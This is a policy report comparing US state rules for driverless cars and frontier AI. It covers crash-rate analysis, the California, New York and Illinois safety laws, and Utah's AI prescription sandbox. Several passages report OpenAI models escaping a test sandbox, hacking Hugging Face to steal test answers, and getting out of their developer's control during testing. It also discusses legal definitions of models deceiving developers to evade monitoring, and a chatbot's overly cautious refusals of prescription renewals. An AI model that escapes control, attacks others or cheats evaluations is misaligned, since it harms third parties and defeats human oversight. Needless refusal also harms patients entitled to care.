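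The eightfold figure is probably much too high. The NHTSA number appears to count each crash once, though most crashes involve more than one car. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. National figures that Waymo cites imply that the average vehicle has a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, so human drivers would have had two or three in 800,000 miles. Tesla's 14 crashes also include minor ones that a person might never report. If only 22% were serious enough to report to the police, as Teoh and colleagues found across the industry, Tesla would have had about three.

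That would put Tesla roughly level with human drivers, though the true share may be higher than 22% because the 2025 amendment had already removed many trivial crashes. The result is still unimpressive for cars that had a safety monitor aboard to prevent crashes.

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July, it said its cars had covered more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). A newsletter critical of the company found six driverless crashes in the federal data for May and June alone (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*), so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. The newsletter counted 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. A November article relayed Electrek's count of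 eight crashes in two months for the Cybercab, Tesla's new taxi without a steering wheel (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

Motorhead's figures imply that Tesla had at least 12 reported crashes per million driverless miles. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, when companies had to report even the lightest contact. Tesla therefore seems to crash more often than Waymo, even though it can leave out more of its minor crashes. But the figures don't show that Tesla injures more people. Motorhead found one injury among the 24 driverless crashes, about as many as would be expected over the same distance at Waymo's Austin rate.

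Cruise ran driverless cars in California, Arizona and Texas at the same time, so its crash record could have been a good test of state rules. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have warranted a police report, including 32 in San Francisco, five in Austin and one in Phoenix. Without Cruise's mileage in each city, these counts do not show where its cars were more dangerous.

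### Why Waymo's rates can't settle the question

Waymo runs much the same driving system everywhere. If California's officials pushed it to fix a fault, its cars in Phoenix would get the fix too. A comparison of crash records in San Francisco and Phoenix would then show no benefit from California's rules, even though they had made both cities safer. Waymo may also have used lessons from its early driverless miles in Phoenix to make its San Francisco cars safer.

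Waymo also chose where and when to operate. It opened its public service in Phoenix, which has wide roads and dry weather, and moved on to harder streets as its software improved. It brought driverless cars to Austin only after years of experience elsewhere. A low crash rate in Austin may be due much more to that experience than to Texas law.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether strict or permissive states have better safety records. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about one fatal crash for every 45 million miles driven on roads other than freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance in Phoenix, and more likely than not none over its distance in Austin.

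State rules can also affect safety by determining which companies can put cars on the road. Comparing Waymo's crash rates across states does not measure this effect. If Tesla's cars turn out to be more dangerous than Waymo's, Texans will have faced a risk that California's permit requirement kept off its streets, even if Waymo's crash rates in Austin and San Francisco are identical.

The rates also leave out tests with a safety driver, the kind that led to the Tempe crash, because Waymo's published mileage covers only cars with nobody at the wheel.

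### A study that could test the rules

In 2019, the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had tested state rules against measures of safety. The work by Waymo and IIHS doesn't fill that gap, because it compares AVs with human drivers rather than comparing different sets of rules.

A better study would compare one company's crash rates before and after a state changed its rules, and do the same over that period in a state that kept its rules. Texas, for example, began enforcing its permit requirement in May 2026, while Arizona's rules stayed the same. Suppose Waymo's injury-crash rate then fell by 0.2 per million miles in Austin and by 0.1 in Phoenix. The fall in Phoenix would reflect better software and anything else that affected both cities. The extra 0.1 in Austin would be the estimated effect of the permit requirement, provided nothing else changed only in Austin at the same time.

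Researchers would need about 94 million miles of driving before the Texas change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of Austin's injury-crash rate. Waymo drove roughly 10 million miles there in the first half of 2026, so at that pace each period would have to last more than four years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by studying more common events, such as minor crashes. The Texas change came after regulators revised the federal reporting thresholds in June 2025, so researchers could use the same definition of a crash before and after it.

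Even then, the Texas permit would be a weak test, because it requires little more than written assurances from the company. If the permit did prompt Waymo to improve its software, Phoenix would benefit too, so the comparison would not show the effect.

Truck testing may allow a better comparison, because Kodiak now has trucks in both Texas and California and researchers could study them on similar highways during the same months. They could measure how many people Kodiak puts in each cab, how often drivers look away from the road, and how often the trucks brake hard. Any effect of state rules would most likely appear in staffing and supervision, because a company can vary these by state far more easily than its software.

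Without mileage records from Texas, the researchers would need Kodiak to share its mileage or the federal government to require it. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage by month and place, and separately for driverless and supervised driving. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its order, saying this would increase the burden on companies and that the order wasn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

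## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

A state's rules for test cars apply only on its own roads, so a company that dislikes them can test elsewhere. A frontier model's developer normally sells the same model throughout the country, which makes a strict state's rules harder to avoid. That should make states less afraid to regulate. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models since September 2025, and the later laws borrowed heavily from California's. New York weakened a much stricter bill to bring it into line with California's law, while Illinois went further than both.

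### The bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which would have been the country's first AI safety law. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers of frontier models would have had to:

- determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure;
- have outside auditors examine their safety practices every year;
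- keep a "kill switch" for shutting a model down.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many operations. Critics worried that a fixed threshold would go out of date, eventually catching routine development while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

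Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, warned Wiener in a letter that August that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. To escape it, a developer would therefore have had to stop offering its models in the most populous state, not just move its offices.

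Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings.

A year later, Newsom signed a law with the same computing threshold and an added revenue threshold, so it also focuses on the largest developers. His objection about size therefore doesn't explain very well why one bill failed and the other passed. The bills' requirements probably mattered more, because the new law didn't require a kill switch or auditors.

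### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Governor of California (2025) said the law would "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" under the law. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. The table draws on summaries by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) and in Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, and on state guidance in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

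| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Large frontier developers |

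A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The company must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and limits such risks, but the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

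Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, though Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom it covers.

Legislators had made other concessions before the bill passed. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

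California is much less strict with AI developers than with driverless-car developers, because SB 53 requires no permit. The law is more like the safety self-assessments that NHTSA invited from car developers, except that publication is compulsory and a company breaks the law if it departs from what it published.

### New York's bill before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill was tougher than SB 53 because it would have banned the release of some models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would pass amendments she had negotiated with its sponsors. The table uses the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two versions.

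| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | Those spending over $100 million a year on computing | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety document | A "safety and security protocol", with less detail required on governance | A safety framework like California's |
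| Report on each new model | Not required | Required before release |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, comes directly from SB 53 (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*).

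New York still requires more than California in a few respects. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership, addresses and contacts before operating a frontier model in the state. This filing is the closest the law comes to a permit, but it does not have to cover whether the model is safe. Large developers also pay fees to cover the cost of the scheme. In other respects New York requires less. Its law adds no whistleblower protection, perhaps because the state's general employment law already covers much of this, and it exempts universities doing research.

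New York's law applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this gives it a better chance than California's SB 53 of surviving a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden interstate trade.

The most important difference may be who can change the rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the legislature. New York's Department of Financial Services can consider new reporting requirements, and a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust will receive companies' reports. New York could become stricter than California without passing another law, if its officials want to and can hire people who understand the reports.

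### Harmonisation, or a stricter state pulled down

Phillips-Robins and Singer welcome New York's changes. Many people had feared that developers would face dozens of conflicting state AI rules. Because New York adopted California's definitions and thresholds, a developer can use much the same framework in both states. Phillips-Robins and Singer say the next question is whether other states will follow, and whether the federal government might adopt a similar standard.

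*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had also passed a requirement for outside audits, but that it was "quietly stripped" during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Springfield Business Journal says New York's version requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's detailed summary of the final law mentions no such duty, and several law firms describe mandatory audits as new in Illinois.

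New York moved toward California's rules by dropping its ban on releasing dangerous models and cutting its maximum fines by 90%, while California changed nothing. California could have adopted the ban, or the two states could have met in between. Researchers who study pollution rules look for this kind of one-sided movement as a sign of a race to the bottom.

This probably wasn't a race in the usual sense, though, because there is no sign that Hochul feared developers would move to California. California had its own law, and developers who moved would still have faced New York's rules if they kept operating in New York. Hochul did not publicly explain the change. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that SB 53 looked less likely to provoke the industry, and say the change was widely seen as a concession to it. Companies that disliked New York's bill could point to California's law as a respectable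 alternative, so one state's weaker rule can evidently lead another state to relax a stricter one even when no company threatens to leave.

How much New York lost depends on what Hochul would have done otherwise. If she would have vetoed the bill, as Newsom did in California, the amended law is clearly better than no law. It's also uncertain how well the ban would have worked, because someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and neither state had much experience judging that. But the ban would have given New York a reason to build that expertise, and it was the only part of either law that set a limit on the models themselves.

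### Illinois adds outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the act as building on the California and New York laws to create a state-driven national standard. The act closely follows those laws' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also strengthens companies' internal channels for employees to report concerns, and bars local governments from regulating AI, much as Texas and Arizona bar cities from regulating driverless cars.

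The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the audit checks whether the company has kept to its own published standards. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

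| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

Audits could catch the kind of failure that led to the Tempe crash, where Uber had sensible rules for its safety drivers but seldom checked that the drivers followed them.

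The Illinois audit is weak because the company writes the standard. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to evade human control, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level, while another promises only to "take account of" that danger. An auditor should record a failure if the first developer skips one test, but the second could skip them all and still pass. California's disengagement reports had a similar fault, because they could make a cautious car company look worse than a reckless one. Journalists and researchers can read the frameworks and criticise the vague ones, but the law still gives companies a reason to promise less.

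A representative of the trade group TechNet objected at a hearing in May that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, the Springfield Business Journal reported. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked legislators to reject the bill, arguing that it would make companies expose sensitive systems to outsiders, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

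OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, all Republican, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits, so its position on audits seems to have shifted, or perhaps it had objected mainly to SB 1047's other requirements. An audit that checks whether a company keeps its own promises is fairly easy to accept. Both companies may also have wanted the law to bind their rivals, and Anthropic told WIRED that it would set a baseline for "every leading AI developer".

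Illinois went further than the other two states at little apparent risk to its economy. None of the leading frontier developers is based there, so it had few jobs or tax payments at stake, yet its audits will cover companies in California. The theory of regulatory competition mostly deals with states that gain a company's business while their neighbours bear the harm. Illinois instead gains protection while companies elsewhere bear most of the cost of complying.

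### Bills in other states, and California's answer

Phillips-Robins and Singer reported in February 2026 that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts Michigan's HB 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill as part of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. None of these bills appears to have become law. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared enacted laws only from California, New York and Illinois.

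California has meanwhile begun to move towards what SB 1047 proposed. Newsom recently signed two bills on AI auditors, which Moses (2026) summarises in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 lets the state designate independent organisations to check AI systems, with the criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state registry from 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor, but they could supply some of the credentials that TechNet said were missing in Illinois.

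In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to work out stronger rules. They published their recommendations on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, lists the main ones:

- the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards;
- independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment;
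- companies would report more kinds of incident and have a verified way to shut a model down, which the state could order in an emergency;
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators agree to speed it up.

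If California adopts them, it will have overtaken Illinois. The announcement doesn't mention Illinois, which is a reason to doubt that this is a race to the top. It cites federal inaction and dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. Illinois had signed its law ten days before the best known of those incidents became public, so it was not reacting to that one. California seems to have acted because something had gone wrong, much as Pennsylvania did when it issued its guidance on driverless cars in 2018.

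### How SB 53 has worked since January 2026

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, so all the evidence so far comes from it. Its supporters meant it to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check what they say. This checking has been harder to put into practice than the companies' part.

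In May, OpenAI published the framework that California's SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no such ratings in the documents for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between June and September. The watchdog alleged at least three breaches of the law in 2026.

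OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed both models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the legal requirements. That answer is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't assess. OpenAI seems to have broken the newer document if it is a binding promise, but if it only describes OpenAI's practices, the law's central duty has little force.

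In February, the watchdog had already accused OpenAI of a breach over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed that too (Nolan, 2026). No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed either complaint. Fines for three violations would total at most $3 million. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, but SB 53 creates no permit that California could revoke.

The public also knows very little about incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

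Legislators held that hearing because OpenAI's models had escaped a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told them that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, show why. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but an incident counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

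1. The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face hack arguably met the first two conditions. The models had bypassed their restrictions to steal the answers to a test, which was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED, however, says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company may not know whether an incident qualifies until someone has investigated, even though the report is meant to prompt that investigation.

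New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, including its gap. Supporters of harmonisation tended to overlook this drawback. If New York had kept the broader incident reporting in its original bill, officials could at least have compared two approaches. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of their internal models. States may therefore be unable to help each other with AI as California helped Arizona and Texas when it investigated Cruise and published its findings.

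Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, though he wrote the bill and has an interest in defending it. The case for the bill's audits is stronger. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it limited them to an 18-day period and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate might have been able to refuse those terms.

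In August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could break through another party's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but probably not a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else.

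California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its own policies, withheld details from investigators, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came from the attorney general's inquiries, not a published incident report. The complaint's caption cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and nuisance, which are much older than SB 53, so the state could already investigate and sue a developer before it had a frontier AI law.

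### Whether developers moved or withheld models

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit its 2024 warning. It was still based in San Francisco in the summer of 2026 and released several models while SB 53 was in force. It supported the audits in Illinois, then asked California for a tougher law. But OpenAI is only one company, and it had many other reasons to stay, including its staff. The New York and Illinois laws have had little chance to drive anyone away, since the duties they impose haven't begun.

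The laws give companies little reason to leave. A developer can publish one framework and use it in every state, so the California effect should work better for frontier AI than it did for road tests. A company that withheld a model from California, New York or Illinois would lose millions of customers to avoid some paperwork and a yearly audit. Start-ups below the revenue threshold are exempt from the most demanding duties wherever they are.

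California's new proposals could make a developer's threat to leave more credible, especially if another state offered lighter rules. A cap on recursive self-improvement would restrict research inside the company, and research is easier to move than customers. The developer could move the restricted work to a laboratory in another state while still selling its models in California, and a court might doubt whether California could regulate what happened there.

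## States that offer AI companies lighter rules

Utah has the closest AI counterpart to Arizona's bid for test fleets. A state office there can waive rules for companies that want to try an AI product on residents, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Utah's pilots are mostly medical, because many rules reserve medical work for licensed people. None involves building a frontier model, so the risk is mainly to patients in Utah.

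### How Utah waives a rule

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Under Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), the office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that lets a company use AI in ways a law or rule might otherwise prevent. The agreement may set the rule aside, reduce the fines, or give the company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty. In December 2024, the office gave ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers, 30 days to correct any conversation that crossed into therapy requiring a license, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

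Companies in any industry can apply. They must show that they have the expertise and money to run the test, a plan for monitoring its risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that enforces the rule must approve a pilot, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outside clinicians review medical proposals. A company may suggest its own safety benchmarks, but the state decides whether to accept them.

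An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for up to three years in all. Companies running prescription pilots report monthly, and the law requires the office to audit every participant. The office can end an agreement "at any time and for any reason", after which the old rule applies again.

Utah therefore has much more control over these companies than Arizona has over a robotaxi operator, and its sandbox works more like a California testing permit.

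Utah's officials promote the sandbox as a national first. Their press release called a pilot with the health company Doctronic "the first state-approved program in the country" to give AI a legal part in decisions on prescription renewals, Deseret News (2026) reported. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, said that "we lead the nation in responsible healthcare policy" (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The pitch is milder than #ditchcalifornia, but it has worked. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said his company chose Utah partly for its "most mature AI sandbox" (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). At one point the office had about 40 new proposals to evaluate, according to a presentation to the state's medical board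 (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*).

### A chatbot that renews prescriptions

Since January 2026, Doctronic's chatbot has renewed Utah residents' prescriptions for drugs on a list of about 190 common ones, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It confirms the patient's identity, looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

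In the pilot's first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The pilot could originally move to its second phase after 250 renewals in total, little more than one per drug on the list. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines, which is a much better test. It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

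In May, Doctronic published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor looked at the rest, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors approved. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would still have no doctor's approval after the second review. The AI would decline the other 280 requests, and about 87 of those refusals would be too cautious. Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who were needlessly turned away, but it might also let more bad renewals through, and the published rates would no longer describe the system in use.

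These figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has started an independent review. It has also set a stricter standard for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds, although the two companies may not count agreement the same way.

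About three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published risk scale to rate the cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed, and reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but officials thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The public's complaints to the office were about customer support, not safety. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service helped patients.

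### What doctors objected to

The members of Utah's medical board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

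The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

The officials were right about the first phase, but the board was arguing about what would happen once doctors stopped checking each case. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, said its members had essentially been told, "you don’t have a say in it". Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that Doctronic does not alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal.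 It does send the information to a database that doctors' record systems can use.

National groups also raised concerns. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by a doctor put patients at risk. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported a suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards. It is unclear whether Doctronic needs permission from the federal Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices and some medical software. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission.

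Utah let the pilot continue, but proposals for new pilots now go to a working group of the medical board before approval.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue a patient's first prescription for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can prescribe only a few creams and gels, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

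| | Doctronic, renewals | Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | Nolla Health, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription | Until 250 in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review decisions afterwards | Second phase | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Doctors check a sample | Third phase | Monthly | Weekly |

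The state describes the Nolla pilot a little differently. It says two doctors must approve each early prescription, and monthly checks of later samples must cover at least 10% of cases. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case it should have refused.

These are small samples for finding rare errors. If doctors checked 100 prescriptions and found no serious mistakes, the true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If they checked 500 and found none, it could be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable evidence for acne cream, since most mistakes would be easy to reverse, but it would be weak evidence for a heart drug.

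Patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. After a severe adverse event, a company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

### Whether a sandbox adds protection or removes it

The effect on safety depends on what the law required before. Utah already allowed only licensed people to prescribe, so the medical pilots replace an existing protection with a custom one. Whether patients end up safer depends on how well the reports and audits work once doctors check only a sample. ElizaChat's agreement is different because an app that avoided providing therapy needed no licence. In return for some leeway near that boundary, the company accepted adult supervision and an emergency procedure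 that it might otherwise have skipped.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who sits on Utah's health AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk but warns about scope creep, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Her warning seems fair, since Utah went from renewing prescriptions to issuing new ones in nine months. But the state narrowed the tasks as it went, and acne is a much safer place to start than most diseases.

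### Texas, Delaware and Montana

Texas included a sandbox in HB 149, its general AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. It needs approval from the state's Department of Information Resources and from any agency whose rules are involved, and it must report every quarter. During the test, the state can't punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The law's own bans still apply, including those on AI intended to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully.

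Delaware has moved more slowly. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI commission to design a sandbox for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Delaware had rewritten its company law earlier that year after companies threatened to leave, so it is used to treating law as a way to attract business. ABC News also lists Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI.

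Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, SB 212, protects the private use of computing power for lawful purposes. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The law does not grant companies waivers or set up tests. It could make it harder for Montana to limit the training of frontier models, but a future legislature could amend it, and preventing a catastrophe would probably count as a compelling interest. The law also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures.

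### Three different prizes

In a sandbox, a state lets a company test a product on residents. A bad prescription, like a crash by a test car, does most of its harm in the state that allowed the test, so officials there have a reason to be careful.

States have much more to gain from data centres, and compete for them mainly with tax breaks and electricity. Louisiana passed a sales tax exemption for large data centres in 2024, and Meta announced a $10 billion site there that December. In August 2025 the state's utility regulators approved three gas-fired power plants to supply it. These deals can raise residents' bills or reduce tax revenue, but they do not change what a developer must do to make a model safe. OpenAI, for example, uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, but still has to follow California's SB 53. A state that depends on a developer's data centre might hesitate to regulate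 that developer, though there is little direct evidence of this so far.

The rules on building frontier models affect catastrophic risk most directly, because a dangerous model could hurt people in every state. Utah's medical sandbox has no effect on this risk, because it waives rules on who may practise medicine and doesn't change the rules on building the underlying models. Texas's sandbox doesn't waive any duties on frontier developers either, because HB 149 created none.

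### Colorado's retreat

There is little sign that other states have cut safeguards to compete with Utah. They seem more to be copying its idea. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona, and Gizmodo reported that the company was also discussing Texas and Missouri. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formally licensing AI medical services.

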